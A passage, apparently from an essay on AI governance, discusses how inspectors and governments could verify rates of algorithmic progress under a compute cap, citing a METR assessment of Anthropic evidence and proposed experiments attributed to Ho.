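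Even with access, and after about 11 weeks of assessment, both METR's researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about what much of the evidence meant. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable under a cap too, because publishing an efficient method would raise the rate that governments were trying to offset. Inspectors could keep the methods confidential and report the measured rate to governments, as long as developers could not stop them from reporting it.

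Some of this work could begin before any agreement. Ho wants larger experiments that remove one innovation at a time, estimates of progress in post-training, and tests of how scarce compute affects research. The last would help most with a cap, because it would help show whether the historical rates would continue. No tests would reveal methods known only to a group breaking the agreement, so governments would still need some margin even with the results.
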